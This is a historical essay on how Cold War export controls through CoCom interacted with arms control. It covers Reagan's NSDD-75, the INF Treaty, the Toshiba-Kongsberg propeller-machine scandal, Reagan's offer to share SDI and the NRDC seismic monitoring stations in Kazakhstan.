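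Carter's two measures also differed in how much they changed. The embargo became stricter in practice, but both governments went on broadly observing SALT II's limits even though the treaty had lost its chance of ratification. For the next few years a tighter embargo coexisted with missile ceilings that no treaty in force required, so denial did not prevent restraint. The restraint was not very demanding, however, because without ratification the Soviet Union could keep about 250 launchers and bombers that the treaty would have made it scrap. It had declared 2,504 in June 1979, and the treaty's ceiling was 2,250.

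## The INF Treaty and tighter controls under Reagan, 1981–1988

On 17 January 1983 President Reagan issued a secret directive, *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), known as NSDD-75, which called for both tighter export controls and arms control negotiations with Moscow. It shows how his government thought the two policies fitted together. Carter had changed both in a single week because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, whereas Reagan meant to pursue them together for years.

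### How NSDD-75 ranked the two policies

Reagan set three tasks for the United States. The first, which would remain its "primary focus", was to compete with the Soviet Union, above all in military power. The second was to encourage political change inside the Soviet Union, within narrow limits. The third was to negotiate agreements that served American interests, on the basis of strict reciprocity. Export controls were part of the first task, and arms control was part of the third.

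In a single sentence on military strategy, Reagan told officials to exploit American advances in military technology and to tighten controls on the transfer of military and dual-use goods. In 1972 the Pentagon had pressed for new weapons while dropping its objection to the Bryant grinders, but Reagan wanted both new weapons and the embargo. He wanted CoCom to add critical technologies to its list, and its members to use the same licensing procedures and enforce them better. He also wanted the allies to control some advanced equipment that was not on the list, including equipment for oil and gas, though he let American farmers go on selling grain.

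Reagan wrote that arms control agreements "are not an end in themselves" but a means to security when combined with a military effort. American proposals had to leave room for new weapons and aim at balanced, verifiable reductions to equal levels. Diplomats were to resist Soviet attempts to make arms control the main subject of U.S.-Soviet relations again.

This ranking gave Washington little scope to trade one policy for the other. If Soviet conduct improved, Washington might offer "carefully calibrated" economic rewards, but these rewards could not change the basic direction of policy. Nixon had held up licences in the hope of political concessions, whereas NSDD-75 contains no offer to relax strategic controls in return for a missile agreement.

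The two policies appear together only in a passage on the allies. Reagan wrote that to build a lasting Western consensus, Washington had to make a serious effort to negotiate arms control, develop a common approach to trade with the East, and push the allies to spend more on defence. A plausible reading is that European governments would find it easier to support rearmament and an embargo if the United States was visibly trying to negotiate. Arms control would then have helped export denial by making the French and West German governments more willing to support it, whereas French officials in the 1970s had implied that arms control would harm export denial. Reagan did not say so, however, and the passage may simply list things the allies cared about.

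In the State Department's *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, which lay behind the directive, officials argued that it was inconsistent to raise the defence budget while letting Western trade contribute directly to Soviet military power. They wanted to pursue competition, internal pressure and negotiation at the same time, but admitted that more pressure might, at least in the short run, make the Soviet leaders more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad.

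### The pipeline dispute and the repair of CoCom

Reagan's first attempt to toughen export policy had divided the alliance. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European firms were supplying much of the equipment, some of it under American licences. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described two camps in Washington, one that wanted to stop or delay the pipeline and another that accepted it but wanted to make Western Europe less vulnerable to a supply cut.

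After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences. *Export Control Policy* (Hirsch 1987) reports that the British government told one such firm, John Brown Engineering, not to comply, and that an Italian firm also broke the embargo. Reagan wanted to punish Moscow for its part in the Polish crackdown, a different purpose from keeping weapons technology out of Soviet hands. A panel of the National Academies later complained that American governments often failed to separate the two purposes, and that this made the allies less willing to cooperate in CoCom.

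By November George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had negotiated a way out of the pipeline sanctions. According to the minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), he told Reagan he found it appalling that the allies had a military strategy and a strategy on values but no economic strategy to complement them. He also expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline whatever Washington did, and wanted the sanctions lifted before then so that they would not look like a failure. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, called the settlement "an agreement to consider an agreement" and pointed out that its promises about CoCom were nothing new. Shultz did not really dispute this, and said himself that the improvements to CoCom were already in progress.

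Reagan announced the settlement on 13 November 1982 and lifted the sanctions the same day. The allies had agreed to strengthen controls on strategic goods, coordinate their credit policies, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. France immediately said it "was not a party to the agreement", according to the digest of New York Times reports in Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982). Later that month, the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982) set out what Reagan wanted from the follow-up studies. NSDD-75 repeats his aims for CoCom almost word for word.

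CoCom's revival had begun before the settlement. At a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, Reagan persuaded the other leaders to call CoCom's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. It was held in January 1982, followed by other high-level meetings in April 1983 and February 1985. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, the members added certain machine tools, dry docks, equipment for making semiconductors, robotics, superalloys, telephone switching equipment and software to the embargo. They also removed less powerful computers, which ended ten years of argument. A group of military experts began to advise the members. The National Academies panel judged that CoCom had become "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

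Geran and Weinrod (1983), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* that détente had persuaded many Western governments not to take the Soviet threat seriously. They saw signs of change in Japan's expulsion of a Soviet diplomat for technological espionage and Britain's tightening of its controls in July 1983. If they were right about détente, a new arms agreement could be expected to make the allies careless again.

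### From the zero proposal to the treaty

INF missiles could reach Western Europe from the Soviet Union, or the Soviet Union from Western Europe, but could not cross the Atlantic. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles of this kind while offering to negotiate about them. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed a zero solution, under which the United States would cancel its Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles if Moscow dismantled its SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, according to a note in the Reagan Library.

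Moscow refused, the first American missiles arrived in late November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union, January 1983–March 1985* documents the administration's efforts through 1984 to bring them back. The main obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme Reagan announced in March 1983 and later offered to share. Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed on new talks in January 1985. The talks were to begin in Geneva in March, a month after CoCom approved its longer list.

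Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader just before these talks began. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, according to the chronology *1987 nuclear disarmament*. In Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan agreed in principle to remove INF missiles from Europe, but he still tied a treaty to limits on SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987. In July he offered to give up the last 100 warheads he had wanted to keep, and *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (1987) welcomed the offer as acceptance of Reagan's 1981 proposal.

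The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987, and the Senate approved it in May 1988. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

The INF Treaty probably changed the value of the embargo very little in either direction. Unlike SALT, it abolished a whole class of missiles, so their potential accuracy no longer mattered. If a technology had been useful only for those missiles, the treaty would have been a substitute for denying its export. But hardly anything on CoCom's industrial list had only one use. The electronics and machine tools that could improve an SS-20 could also improve an intercontinental missile or a submarine, neither of which the treaty covered.

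### The propeller machines

The biggest export control scandal of the decade concerned submarines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the sales behind it. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics firm Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for another $10.7 million.

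CoCom banned the sale because its members could not sell machines with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc. An axis is a direction in which a machine can move its cutter or the metal, and a machine that controls many axes at once can cut a complicated curved surface smoothly. The large machines had nine axes and the smaller ones five. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the first four had two axes and would go to a civilian plant, and it described the later ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for a simpler model. All eight machines went to Leningrad, where they were running by the end of 1984.

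Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. American officials said that Soviet submarines had suddenly become much quieter, by a factor of twenty in one account. Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody had a good measurement of it. The Pentagon's public figure, "at least $1 billion," was at the bottom of that range (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). An unnamed congressman told Japan's trade minister that the U.S. Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

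Some people had reasons to exaggerate. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst who worked on the affair recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharply higher spending on submarines and anti-submarine warfare.

Toshiba had the opposite interest. Its lawyers reported that workers installing the machines in 1983 had seen similar French ones already in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. An American official replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". This is a reasonable answer, but it shows only that the submarines became quieter after the machines arrived. StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2005), on a military news site, offers another cause: two American sailors, John Walker and Jerry Whitworth, sold Moscow secrets that showed how easily the U.S. Navy could hear Soviet submarines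 and what would make them quieter. Both explanations could be true, since the spies may have revealed the problem and the machines helped to solve it. Submarines also make engine and pump noise, which better propellers do not reduce. The machines probably helped, but the evidence does not show how much.

Even the size of the harm depends on which submarines received the propellers. Quiet attack submarines could have threatened American ships and missile submarines. Quiet missile submarines would have made the Soviet deterrent harder to destroy in a first strike. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, that would have been partly a gain for both sides.

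The sales began in the same year as the campaign to revive CoCom, and the later deliveries came while ministers were meeting to strengthen it. The embargo list already covered the machines, so a longer list would not have helped. The controls failed because officials in Tokyo and Oslo accepted what the companies told them. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, adds that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on Soviet orders since the early 1970s. The allied governments investigated and found more violations.

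### 1987 and 1988, month by month

The treaty talks and the scandal reached their decisive stage in the same months, so comparing their dates gives a rough test of whether progress in one policy slowed the other.

| Date | Export controls | INF |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | Washington lifts controls on non-strategic oil and gas equipment, and presents its evidence on Toshiba and Kongsberg to CoCom | |
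| February 1987 | The National Academies call for lighter controls within the West and a stronger CoCom | Gorbachev separates INF from missile defence |
| April–July 1987 | The press reports the sales, Japan admits a violation, and the Senate votes to ban Toshiba imports | Gorbachev accepts the worldwide elimination of longer-range INF missiles |
| 18 September 1987 | The White House praises new Japanese and Norwegian controls and opposes sanctions | Agreement in principle |
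| December 1987 | | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| March 1988 | New charges that Toshiba sold chip factories to the Soviet bloc | |
| May–June 1988 | | The Senate approves the treaty, and it enters into force |
| August 1988 | Sanctions against Toshiba and Kongsberg become law | |

At the start of 1987, Washington was relaxing some export controls. Malcolm Baldrige, the Secretary of Commerce, said controls on oil and gas equipment were no longer effective because other countries sold similar goods. The National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. Richard Perle, who had led the hard line on controls at the Pentagon, called the estimate "complete rubbish" and complained that the administration was too ready to give in to commercial pressure. The relaxation preceded the INF Treaty, but Hirsch, writing at the time, attributed it to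 worries about American competitiveness and shifts of power within the cabinet. He thought Gorbachev's reforms had not affected American controls at all.

The Toshiba affair then pushed policy toward tighter controls while the INF negotiations were succeeding. The Senate passed an import ban by 95 votes to 2 according to Hirsch, or 92 to 5 according to the Christian Science Monitor. During the uproar, Gorbachev offered to scrap his last INF missiles, and the negotiators reached an agreement in principle two months later.

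On the day of that agreement, the White House issued a separate statement on the diversions (Reagan Library 1987). The administration defended CoCom but opposed the sanctions before Congress, because it thought the real problem was weak national control systems and wanted allied governments to fix them. The statement does not mention the missile treaty. Hirsch reports that the administration also feared retaliation and harm to CoCom, and that the American electronics industry depended on Toshiba. In the CIA analyst's account, a senior diplomat accused him of trying to undermine relations between the United States and Japan. In these sources, nobody seems to have worried about upsetting Moscow.

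The allies did not relax their controls either. Japan changed its export law in 1987 to let the trade ministry restrict exports on international security grounds, according to a National Academies study of Japanese controls, and Norway introduced a new law that autumn. This counts against the prediction that an arms agreement would make governments careless about the embargo. The evidence is weak, though, because both governments were under intense American pressure and had just been publicly embarrassed.

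Congress imposed its sanctions about three months after the Senate approved the treaty. The sanctions were part of a large trade bill that the House and Senate had been negotiating since 1987, so the delay had little to do with INF. Besides punishing the two companies, Congress wrote a rule for future offenders. *Section 2410a* of the U.S. Code applies it to violations of CoCom's rules that substantially improve Soviet capabilities in fields such as submarine warfare or ballistic missiles and do serious harm to "the strategic balance of forces". Congress used this balance to justify a stricter embargo soon after the Senate had approved a treaty that, in its supporters' view, improved it.

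### Did toughness on technology help the treaty?

The best case that it did rests on the allies. Britain, Italy, West Germany and Belgium had to accept American missiles on their soil, despite large protest movements, before Moscow had much reason to bargain over them. When Reagan announced the end of the missile negotiations in November 1987, he praised the allies for holding firmly to the zero proposal throughout (Reagan Library, 1987). Five years earlier, on the day he settled the pipeline dispute, a reporter asked him whether there was new hope for arms reductions. Reagan said yes, to the extent that the alliance was "more united than it's ever been" (Reagan Library, 1982).

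This is a direct contemporary statement that agreement on trade with the East improved the chances of arms control. But he was answering a reporter's question on the White House lawn, and he had good reason to present the settlement as a success. In the released minutes of the cabinet discussion four days earlier, nobody mentions the missiles. More importantly, Reagan's own sanctions had caused the quarrel. Britain and Italy were due to receive missiles, and firms in both countries had defied him over the pipeline. If the settlement helped INF, it did so because Washington gave up controls its allies rejected in exchange for ones they could support. In that case, a joint embargo would help arms control, while a unilateral one would harm it.

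A second argument is that Reagan's record of toughness protected him at home, but any such protection probably came from his military build-up rather than from export controls. Carter had struggled to get SALT II through the Senate partly because critics thought him weak, a charge that was hard to make against Reagan. Yet Reagan's record did not satisfy the right of his own party. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Vows to Press for Cut in Long-Range Arms* reported from a meeting of Republican presidential candidates in September 1987 that Senator Bob Dole was sceptical of the treaty and that Jack Kemp and Pat Robertson opposed it. Reagan's administration also spent a year fighting the Toshiba sanctions, which it would have welcomed if it had wanted to use export controls as political cover.

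Most senators saw no conflict between the INF Treaty and tighter export controls. At least 92 had voted to ban Toshiba's products, and the treaty needed 67 votes in a full Senate, so at least 59 senators must have supported both.

Reagan believed in putting pressure on Moscow. In his radio address on the pipeline settlement (Reagan Library 1982), he said that the Soviets might negotiate more seriously if they knew the United States was serious about its security, and that Western trade had spared them hard economic choices. Gorbachev later made most of the concessions while CoCom was still refusing exceptions for the Soviet Union. But the embargo was a small part of the pressure on him. Even the Pentagon put its cost to the Soviet military at no more than $1 billion a year, a small sum for a superpower's armed forces. The missiles in Western Europe, which could reach Soviet territory, gave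 him a much more direct reason to want this treaty.

Other accounts give more weight to Gorbachev's own choices. He began with a test moratorium that Washington had not matched, and he dropped the link to SDI although Reagan had not given up the programme. According to *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty*, some American observers noticed that he dropped the link days after a damaging report on the Iran-Contra affair, so he may have been responding to events in Washington. The Rosenzweig Center says he found the United States too hesitant about arms reduction and began cutting Soviet forces unilaterally in the spring of 1988. A leader who was only yielding to pressure would have had little reason to go further than the treaty required. Economic strain may still have shaped what he wanted, but it had many causes besides the Western embargo.

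The evidence that technology controls hindered the treaty is weaker still. Soviet negotiators left Geneva in 1983 over the missile deployments and then argued mainly about SDI. If the embargo had mattered much to them, as a grievance or a burden, they would probably have asked for relief in return for a treaty. The State Department's history describes an American agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations. Trade might have come up under bilateral relations, but strategic technology was not a separate item, and Gorbachev accepted the treaty without any promise to loosen CoCom's controls.

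## Arms control that required sharing technology: missile defence and monitoring equipment

Gorbachev raised American export controls in the arms talks at least once. In Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, fourteen months before he signed the INF Treaty, he cited them as a reason not to believe Reagan's offer to share the results of SDI with the Soviet Union. SALT and the INF Treaty limited weapons without requiring either side to hand over the technology behind them, so Washington could sign both and keep its embargo. A treaty that depended on shared missile defences would have required Washington to give Moscow the kind of technology that CoCom existed to withhold.

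### The offer to share missile defences

Reagan wanted to answer the Soviet fear that a country with a working missile defence might attack first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. In June 1986, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's discussions, he told his advisers that the Soviets genuinely believed Washington wanted this advantage, and he outlined a remedy. Both sides would continue their research, and each would invite the other to watch any tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to cut ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the cuts. Once tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it with the other side.

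Reagan's officials struggled to turn this into a plan. Jay Keyworth, his science adviser, had suggested in December 1985 that the two governments jointly control defences in space, and an interagency group studied the idea. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter) to President Reagan* reports that the group feared Moscow might secretly disable a jointly run system, or learn enough about it to design countermeasures.

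The group also drew up criteria for judging other schemes. Sharing should convince Moscow that the United States was not seeking superiority, but it also had to be "consistent with U.S. technology transfer policy" and leave the defence invulnerable to countermeasures. These aims conflicted, because giving Soviet engineers more knowledge of the system would help Moscow trust the promise but also make it easier for them to copy or defeat the system.

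The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan offered in Reykjavik to sign a treaty committing the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as the two sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would not build such a defence and would respond to SDI differently. At the end of the afternoon, Reagan suggested that both sides go ahead, and that if the Soviets did better, they could give their defence to the Americans.

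According to the American notetaker's summary in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the President seriously about sharing. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". Sharing its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution", which he did not expect.

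Two of his three examples were fair. Washington kept its controls on oil and gas equipment until January 1987, and CoCom embargoed advanced machine tools. The third, milk factories, was probably an exaggeration, since a dairy has little military use.

Even so, his conclusion did not strictly follow. A government may refuse to sell ordinary machinery to an enemy and still share an expensive defence if sharing makes its own country safer. Reagan made this argument the next morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records that he promised to share the results of American research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would not threaten anyone.

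Gorbachev was nevertheless right about Reagan's government. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* from February 1987 record Shultz reminding his colleagues that they were offering "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He thought the world would share the benefits when the superpowers abolished ballistic missiles. Weinberger said that the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some".

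Reagan himself seems to have meant his offer to share missile defence. He told Gorbachev he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits, and at the February meeting he proposed an international defence against any ballistic missile. *When the World's at Stake*, a War on the Rocks review of a volume of declassified documents, concludes that Reagan was sincere about abolishing nuclear weapons.

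But even a sincere president could not guarantee that the promise would be kept. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, recalls in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that in 1986 the programme had few if any technical accomplishments that could have prompted a great arms race. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, probably long before there was a system to share. His successors would have had to keep his word over the objections of officials who thought like Weinberger.

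### The dispute over testing

By the final session on 12 October, Reagan and Gorbachev had come close to a deal. Both wanted to halve their strategic weapons within five years, and they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten. Under the deal, neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty during those ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for the whole period. Reagan wanted to test outside the laboratory too, within what his government thought the treaty allowed, and the talks broke down over this disagreement.

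This disagreement would probably have sunk the deal even if Gorbachev had believed the offer to share. He included the laboratory limit in the proposals he brought to the first meeting, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, so it was not a response to anything Reagan said about sharing in Reykjavik. On the last afternoon, Reagan again offered to make the defence available to the Soviets, and Gorbachev replied only that Reagan should look again at the Soviet text, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). After a break, the two men argued for another eighty minutes. Neither mentioned sharing in the American memorandum or in the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Gorbachev said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan accepted a ban on tests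 in space.

Other evidence suggests that Moscow cared more about restraining SDI than about obtaining it. Pavel Palazhchenko, Gorbachev's interpreter, later wrote that many on the Soviet side thought they could not stop the programme but hoped to slow it enough to prevent an arms race in space. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reports that after the summit, Gorbachev and his chief arms negotiator both said publicly that they had not asked the United States to renounce SDI, only to keep it at the research stage for ten years. Gorbachev had also told Reagan, in a conversation published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, that he feared American policy rested on an illusion of technological superiority. Having taken that position, he would have found it awkward to accept American technology as the basis of a treaty.

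The embargo may still have affected the outcome indirectly. In the last session Gorbachev objected that tests in space would help the United States build a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles. If he had been certain of getting the same defence, he would have had less reason to object.

But the timing of Reagan's offer limited how much it could reassure Gorbachev. Reagan promised to share the system once it worked, but Gorbachev was worried about the years before then, when the Soviet Union would be scrapping its missiles while American engineers tested a defence against them. A looser export policy would have made the promise more credible, but it would not have reduced the risk to the Soviet Union during those years.

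Later events also suggest that sharing was not essential. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on INF missiles to SDI, and the two governments later signed the INF Treaty and START I without any agreement to share missile defences. That same month the State Department was looking for another way around the testing dispute, by agreeing on physical thresholds, such as the power of a laser or the speed of an interceptor, below which either side could test freely. Weinberger and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected for reasons unrelated to export controls. Weinberger did not want to haggle with the Soviets over watts, and Adelman called the idea an unverifiable "swamp".

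Sharing missile defence technology would have required Washington to end export denial for that technology. Arms control and export denial were therefore incompatible here, as they had not been under SALT. But this was at most a minor cause of the failure in Reykjavik, because Gorbachev's main demand was a limit on American tests.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

In the same year, a private project put American monitoring equipment near a highly secret Soviet nuclear test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to show that scientists could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Nearby seismometers can detect the waves an underground explosion sends through rock, help distinguish the explosion from an earthquake, and measure its size. On 22 May 1986 the NRDC proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly staff monitoring stations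 around the main test sites in both countries. They signed an agreement six days later.

In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) says that the Americans then raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained the export licence they needed "in a little more than a week". Cochran negotiated the agreement for the NRDC, so he is a participant and an advocate. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

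The first instruments were surface seismometers and portable, battery-powered digital recorders, most of them on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Scripps then began buying more than $600,000 worth of better equipment. Soviet workers drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less seismic noise, for new high-frequency instruments. In early 1987 the two teams were installing these instruments and, at each station, a recording system that included a PDP 11/73, a small American computer.

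The licence took less time than the eighteen days CoCom allowed for deciding on an exception, and CoCom was still refusing exceptions for the Soviet Union. The first instruments therefore probably either fell below the level that required CoCom's approval or were exempt because they remained American property in the care of an American team. Cochran mentions the licence only in describing the first phase, and he does not discuss CoCom or the licensing of the computers.

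The project ran into visa restrictions in the United States. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites for matching stations in Nevada. The Reagan administration did not act on their visas until after they were due to travel, and then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring an explosion's size from the speed of its shock wave in the nearby rock. Otherwise they could stay for only seven days. They refused, so the two teams met in California and chose the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The administration imposed the same condition when the NRDC invited three seismologists to work on the stations for two months.

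Cochran accuses the administration of obstructing the project because it did not want a test ban. He had an interest in saying so, but Reagan openly told Gorbachev in Reykjavik that a comprehensive ban was not "in the cards for the foreseeable future". Reagan wanted better verification of an older treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons, and preferred to use CORRTEX for this. The Soviet government thought that a country could not rely on CORRTEX to measure another country's tests, because the results depended on the host's information about the rock and the cable's placement.

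The stations also threatened to weaken the American accusation that Moscow had broken the 150-kiloton limit on tests. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from far away than an equal American one. The officials who made the accusation had not corrected for this properly and had overestimated Soviet tests. The project could measure the difference by recording American explosions of known size from Kazakhstan. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

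The Soviet government imposed restrictions too. After it resumed testing in February 1987, it required the stations to shut down around each Soviet test. A military officer flew in beforehand to see that the teams sealed the instruments, and the teams could not restart them until another official came. Cochran estimated that the stations lost about half their operating time. He did not think this defeated the project's purpose, which was to detect secret tests rather than announced ones, but the shutdowns showed that Moscow saw the measurements as sensitive.

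### Monitoring equipment under INF and START

The INF Treaty brought American monitoring equipment to the Soviet Union. It let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk for up to thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The American inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and they had an X-ray machine to examine some missiles in their containers.

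START I required the two sides to exchange recordings of telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, and restricted the encryption of these signals. The data helped each side check the other's declarations about how much a missile could lift and how many warheads it could carry. Each side mainly shared information about its own missiles.

CoCom had dissolved by the time START I entered into force in December 1994, so it could not have obstructed the exchanges the treaty then required, although national export licences are a separate matter. The Votkinsk equipment is a better test of whether the embargo hindered arms control, since the Americans installed it while CoCom was still operating. There is nothing in Cochran's account or the Reykjavik records about whether it needed a licence or a CoCom exception, so Votkinsk is not evidence that the allies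 relaxed the embargo for arms control. If they did grant an exception, they accepted that a treaty could justify one. If the equipment needed none because American inspectors kept control of it, the treaty and the embargo never conflicted.

### Equipment that measures and equipment that adds military power

Shared missile defences and seismic stations both required American technology to enter the Soviet Union, but they would have affected Soviet power very differently.

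| | Shared missile defence | Seismic station |
|---|---|---|
| Use to Soviet forces | Could stop American missiles | Little direct use |
| Who would run it | Soviet forces, if Washington shared the system fully | American and Soviet scientists together |
| What Soviet engineers could learn | How to copy or defeat the system | How to operate the instruments |
| Whose secrets were most at risk | American | Soviet |

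The last row helps explain who wanted the restrictions. Export controls protect the sender from what the recipient might gain, but with monitoring equipment the host often has more to fear, because the equipment reveals what the host is doing. The United States licensed the first seismometers in days, while the Soviet Union insisted that the seismometers be switched off during Soviet tests.

Who controls the equipment also matters. At the Kama River truck plant, the American seller had refused to let its staff monitor how the Soviets used the computer. In Kazakhstan, pairs of American seismologists took turns working at the stations, so watching over the equipment was already part of their job. They still couldn't prevent a Soviet colleague from learning about an instrument, but the risk was smaller if studying it revealed little about how to make another. Shared missile defences could not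 have worked this way, because if Americans kept control of the system, Moscow would have had to trust them not to turn it off.

The distinction is least clear for electronics. In 1970, Washington let the Soviets buy oil-exploration equipment. Its seismic sensors were harmless enough, but the array processors that analysed their signals were not. A computer at a seismic station raises the same problem in a milder form, and so would verification devices for AI chips if they contained advanced processors.

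Scale can also change the risk. Cochran cites a calculation that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on explosions above one kiloton even if Moscow tried to muffle the blasts in large underground cavities. Three stations with visiting scientists were easy to supervise, but a permanent network of 25 would have needed more computers, spare parts and trained Soviet staff, and licensing officials might have looked at it more closely.

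Missile defence used some of the same components as monitoring equipment. In a talk printed alongside Cochran's in 1987, Yonas said that SDI had advanced most in small interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, and he credited miniature sensors, computers and propulsion. The electronics in a seismometer might help someone build such an interceptor, even though the seismometer itself would not. An export official therefore has to examine a monitoring system's parts as well as its purpose.

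Measurements can have military value even when the equipment does not. Cochran noted that Soviet scientists could use the project's methods to improve their own estimates of American explosions. Missile telemetry can help a country verify compliance with a treaty, but it can also help that country design defences against the missile. Reagan's plan to let Soviet observers watch SDI tests would have raised the same problem, because observers who could confirm that a defence worked might also have learned where it failed.

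## Why controls were loosened: China in the 1980s and the Soviet bloc after 1989

The allies loosened CoCom's embargo most clearly for China in the 1970s and 1980s and for the Soviet bloc after 1989, for reasons other than the seismic stations in Kazakhstan or Reagan's offer to share missile defences. If limits on weapons had made export denial less necessary, the effect should appear in these two cases. But China never signed a bilateral arms treaty with the United States, and CoCom agreed its main cuts for the Soviet bloc before the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I.

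### China: easier terms without a treaty

In the 1950s CoCom treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. After Chinese troops fought in Korea, the allies ran a stricter embargo through a separate working group, ChinCom. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that ChinCom was meant to punish China, while CoCom was preparing for a long competition with Moscow. The allies ended this "China differential" in 1957. But according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), they introduced a new one in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. They stopped licensing 42 items for China while simplifying the procedure for the Soviet Union.

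The second differential was meant to slow China's weapons programme. By March 1975 CoCom had removed 41 of the differential's 42 items, even though China had accepted no limits on the programme and had gone on testing. The remaining item was computers, which American delegates had argued in 1968 could help China build more powerful warheads and more accurate missiles.

The United States and its allies loosened the controls on China as Nixon improved relations with Beijing. In December 1969 he let American companies buy Chinese goods through third countries. He lifted the total American embargo in April 1971 and two months later listed 47 categories of non-strategic goods that firms could export. In January 1972, a month before he visited China, CoCom's members accepted a Japanese proposal to abolish ChinCom.

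Gong gives more weight to competition among exporters. Japan, Britain and France wanted the Chinese market well before Nixon opened it to Americans. In April 1969 the State Department reported that looser rules would help American firms compete and remove a source of friction with the allies. Commerce helps explain what the allies wanted, but it explains Nixon's policy less well. When about forty American businesspeople first attended the Canton trade fair in 1972, they signed contracts worth $1.78 million, less than one per cent of the fair's total. American firms may have hoped for much more, but China was not yet an important customer.

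In the 1980s China gained better access to Western technology than the Soviet Union had. In 1981 the Reagan administration decided to favour exports to China at twice the technical level it allowed for the Soviet Union, although the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) notes that the meaning of "two times" was unclear. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* describes how Reagan's officials moved China into the same licensing group as the NATO countries in November 1983. China was still the only country in that group whose purchases were subject to CoCom review. In 1985 CoCom agreed on a technical threshold, the China Green Line, below which governments could approve sales to China without sending them to Paris for full review.

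The value of American export licences approved for China rose from $374 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, then fell to $3.4 billion in 1986. These figures measure approvals rather than completed sales, and total American exports to China were lower in 1986 than in 1980.

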